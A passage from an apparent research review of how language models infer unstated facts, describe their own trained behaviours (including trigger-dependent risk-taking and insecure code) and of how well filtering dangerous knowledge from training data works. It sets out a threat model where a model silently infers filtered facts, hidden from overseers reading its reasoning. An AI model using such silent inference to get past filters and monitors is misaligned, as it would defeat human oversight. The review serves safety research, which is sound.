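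The team mathematically analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. The model could learn the task when two of its matrices, W_O and W_V, were trained as separate matrices, but not when a single matrix replaced their product. With separate matrices, gradient descent favours a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Solutions that reuse a few directions have smaller norms, so gradient descent favours storing "lives in Paris" and "speaks French" together over storing them apart. The result suggests why training might favour a reusable concept over a list of separate facts, but it concerns a tiny model and stated facts, so it does not directly explain how Gemma identified Tokyo.

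### When the latent fact is the model's own behaviour

The latent fact can also be about the model itself, as in the experiment on risky choices from *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by Betley and colleagues. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* describes repeating the experiment on Gemma 3 12B with 288 multiple-choice questions. One question offered a choice between a meme that would certainly get 100 likes and a meme that would get either 1,000 or none. Gemma learned to make the intended choice in about 97% of new cases, and when asked about its attitude to risk, its answers matched its training.

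Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, measured this for making risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The table shows how often the models' answers about themselves matched their training.

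| Trained behaviour | LoRA on all layers, rank 32 | LoRA on one layer, rank 1 | One trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Word game, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Word game, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

When LoRA has a rank of 1, A has a single row, so Ax is one number and LoRA can only add multiples of the same vector. This version did nearly as well as the full one, which is further evidence for the steering-vector account. The vectors were specific to each behaviour. Those for risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and using one in place of the other gave matching answers only 10% to 22% of the time.

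The models could have produced these scores without examining themselves. One test question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", with a one-word answer. A vector that pushes every output towards risk would produce the answer "risk". In the Gemma repeat, removing "you" from the questions made little difference, and steering affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. Both results suggest there is no separate mechanism for self-awareness.

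*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the steering-vector result differently, as suggesting that self-description comes at least partly from introspection. It also cites stronger evidence from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices, which a general push towards one word would not explain.

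Self-description is less reliable when the behaviour depends on a trigger. Gemma learned to take risks only when the trigger was present, but it could not report having one. In one version of the test, the original model claimed to have a trigger as often as the trained model did. The researchers suggest that Gemma may be too small, or that the success Betley's team had with triggers was partly luck. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also notes that these effects weaken when a behaviour depends on a trigger.

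## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Developers filter dangerous information out of training data in the hope that the model will never learn it and so cannot reveal it. The main alternative is to add safeguards after pretraining, for example by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. These safeguards leave the knowledge in the weights, and further finetuning can often bring it out again. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download and finetune them.

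The results in *Connecting the Dots* suggest a way that filtering could fail too. The argument has three premises:

1. After a developer deletes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact, other documents still contain indirect evidence of it.
2. A model can combine that evidence and infer the fact.
3. The model can do so without writing any reasoning that an overseer could read.

If a model can infer a deleted fact from the remaining training data without writing out its reasoning, deletion may not remove the knowledge, and overseers may not notice. A model that worked out the fact in writing would also get around the filter, but overseers might catch it by reading its reasoning.

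### Evidence that a filter would miss

In the Locations task, a filter that deleted every document identifying City 50337 as Paris would delete none of the 25,225 training documents. Deleting every document that mentions City 50337 would work, but only because the codename marks all the relevant ones. Hints about a pathogen might appear in ordinary laboratory protocols, which share no such label. Removing all protocols from the training data would make the model much less useful to biologists.

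The Coins task shows how little each document needs to contribute. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a coin is equally likely to have a bias of 0.7 or 0.8. One head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. One tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Over its 1,500 flips, a coin with a bias of 0.8 would typically give 1,200 heads and 300 tails. The odds in favour of 0.8 then become

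(8/7)¹²⁰⁰ × (2/3)³⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.

Together, the flips are overwhelming evidence that the coin is biased, but a filter that judges documents one at a time could not find that evidence, because a fair coin would produce the same documents in different proportions.

Rathi and Radford (2026) acknowledge a related problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their filter detects text about a subject as a proxy for text that makes a model better at that subject. The two don't overlap perfectly, so the filter can miss influential text. They note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps of French in English documents. This wasn't inductive OOCR, because the French was explicit, but a filter that sorted whole documents by their main language would have missed it.

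They suggest that developers could instead estimate how much each text contributes to a dangerous ability, and filter on that estimate. This might catch hints that a subject filter misses. Evidence spread as thinly as the coin flips would probably still be hard to catch, because each document has so little influence.

Whether a real corpus contains enough hints is much less clear. Treutlein's team used the location of Paris to generate the distances, so they knew that the evidence was sufficient. A developer who filters a corpus doesn't know whether the remaining text implies a dangerous fact. Some dangerous facts may follow from general principles and standard methods. Others may depend on the result of one experiment that nothing else in the corpus implies, in which case deleting the reports of that experiment would remove the fact.

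### Whether a model could combine it

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because the ability was unreliable even on simple tasks and real cases would require much more complex reasoning. But they expected the ability to improve with model size, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that a real safety problem would have the same structure as a toy task such as Locations.

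"Connecting the Dots" also gives reasons why the inference could be harder or easier in ordinary pretraining than in its experiments. Its finetuning data consisted entirely of evidence about a few latent facts, whereas in a pretraining corpus such evidence is scattered among a huge number of irrelevant documents. But a pretraining corpus is also far more varied, which might help, as varied wording did in Berglund's chatbot experiments.

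The experiments on Gemma give another reason to doubt whether a model could infer a dangerous fact that was filtered out of its training data. In those experiments, training only had to connect a new label to something the model already knew about, such as Tokyo. If a filter removes the text that describes a dangerous fact, the model may have no existing concept to connect and would have to build one from simpler parts. GPT-3.5 did this poorly when it had to compose two functions.

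The five tasks and Greenblatt's tests of newer models provide stronger evidence for silent inference, at least of simple facts. But a model that infers a fact silently might still need to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult with it. Rathi and Radford expect this of advanced models, and point out that the written reasoning would give monitoring software more to detect. This helps a developer who runs the model on its own servers, but if someone downloads the weights and runs the model privately, nobody else sees the reasoning.

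### How filtering has performed

In tests, filtering has worked well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether filtering could keep them ignorant of biology related to weapons. The team used another language model to compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, a weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have removed.

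The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

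The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge after the same training. A model that learns a subject this slowly from explicit text is unlikely to have inferred much of it from hints.

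Filtering did not stop the models from using the information when it was in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

The team also trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting to make them even less knowledgeable, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false text familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions. A rising score on such tests therefore doesn't prove that a model has inferred the missing facts through inductive OOCR.

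Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter that removes individual tokens, so that a mostly harmless document can stay in the corpus. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve closely related knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how well each model predicted medical text, then worked out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If the filtered model used C and an unfiltered model would need only C*, then

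slowdown = C / C*.

Removing medical tokens slowed the largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, measured in computing power, while removing whole documents slowed it by a factor of around 30. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering medical tokens. The first replaces each token with a placeholder. The second leaves the token visible, which keeps the sentence readable, but does not train the model to predict it. They cite *Connecting the Dots* when they warn that a model might still learn something about the visible tokens, because it uses them to predict the words that follow. The distance questions in Locations similarly included the codename, and Treutlein's team trained the model only on the answer, yet it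 learned what the codename stood for.

The visible tokens seem to matter. An attacker needed about four times as much text to teach the largest models medicine after replacement as after the second method. This result fits the warning, but Rathi and Radford did not test whether inference from visible tokens caused it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tracked how well a model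 predicts medical papers, and this ability may recover long before the model can answer questions about weapons-related biology.

Suppression acts on what a model has learned from any source, while a filter can only act on documents. Glarou and Jaggi's models also became worse at medical text outside the suppressed documents. Suppression might therefore counteract some knowledge that a model inferred from hints, though Glarou and Jaggi did not test this.

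### A narrow gap in a large model

All three studies removed a whole subject, including much of the indirect evidence, which left the models little to reason from. A filter that searches for words such as "pathogen" will catch explicit descriptions and also many of the laboratory protocols that worried Treutlein's team. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text, but they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

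Inductive OOCR is a worry when a model knows almost everything around a missing fact. GPT-3.5 was in that position with City 50337, since it knew a great deal of geography and lacked only the meaning of one codename. A developer could create a similar gap by deleting only the most dangerous details so that the model stays useful to scientists. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores in biology, and when they made it more aggressive, performance fell across the board. A narrow cut avoids much of this loss but leaves more of the surrounding evidence in place.

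The models were also small. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they caution that this trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Such a model might also need fewer hints to infer what the filter removed.

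O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from only a small part of the training data. They say filtering is less reliable at suppressing tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. Inductive OOCR would be an exception to their hypothesis, since a model could acquire precise knowledge from documents that never state it.

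A direct test would delete one fact from a large model's training data, keep the rest of the subject, and check whether the model knew the fact anyway. None of these studies did this. It would be hard to do well, because the model might have learned the fact from a statement the filter missed. Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Treutlein's team avoided this problem by inventing the codenames, so no earlier document could have explained them.

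Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has tried removing a narrower range of material from the training of a much larger model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, builds on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks to limit misuse. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of the new model trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

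General skill could explain this without any inductive OOCR. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot kept general coding tasks in the training data. Finding a flaw to exploit takes many of the same skills as finding one to fix. In the test, the model also received the program's source code and a short hint for each task, so it did not have to recall everything from training.

Moonshot built the model on the existing Kimi K3 and removed security-related data from two later stages, mid-training and reinforcement learning. Any explicit accounts of hacking in K3's original pretraining data could therefore still have contributed to the 81% score. The result suggests that an ability can survive the removal of its most obvious training data, but it doesn't show whether the model inferred the missing knowledge or learned it from explicit accounts in pretraining.
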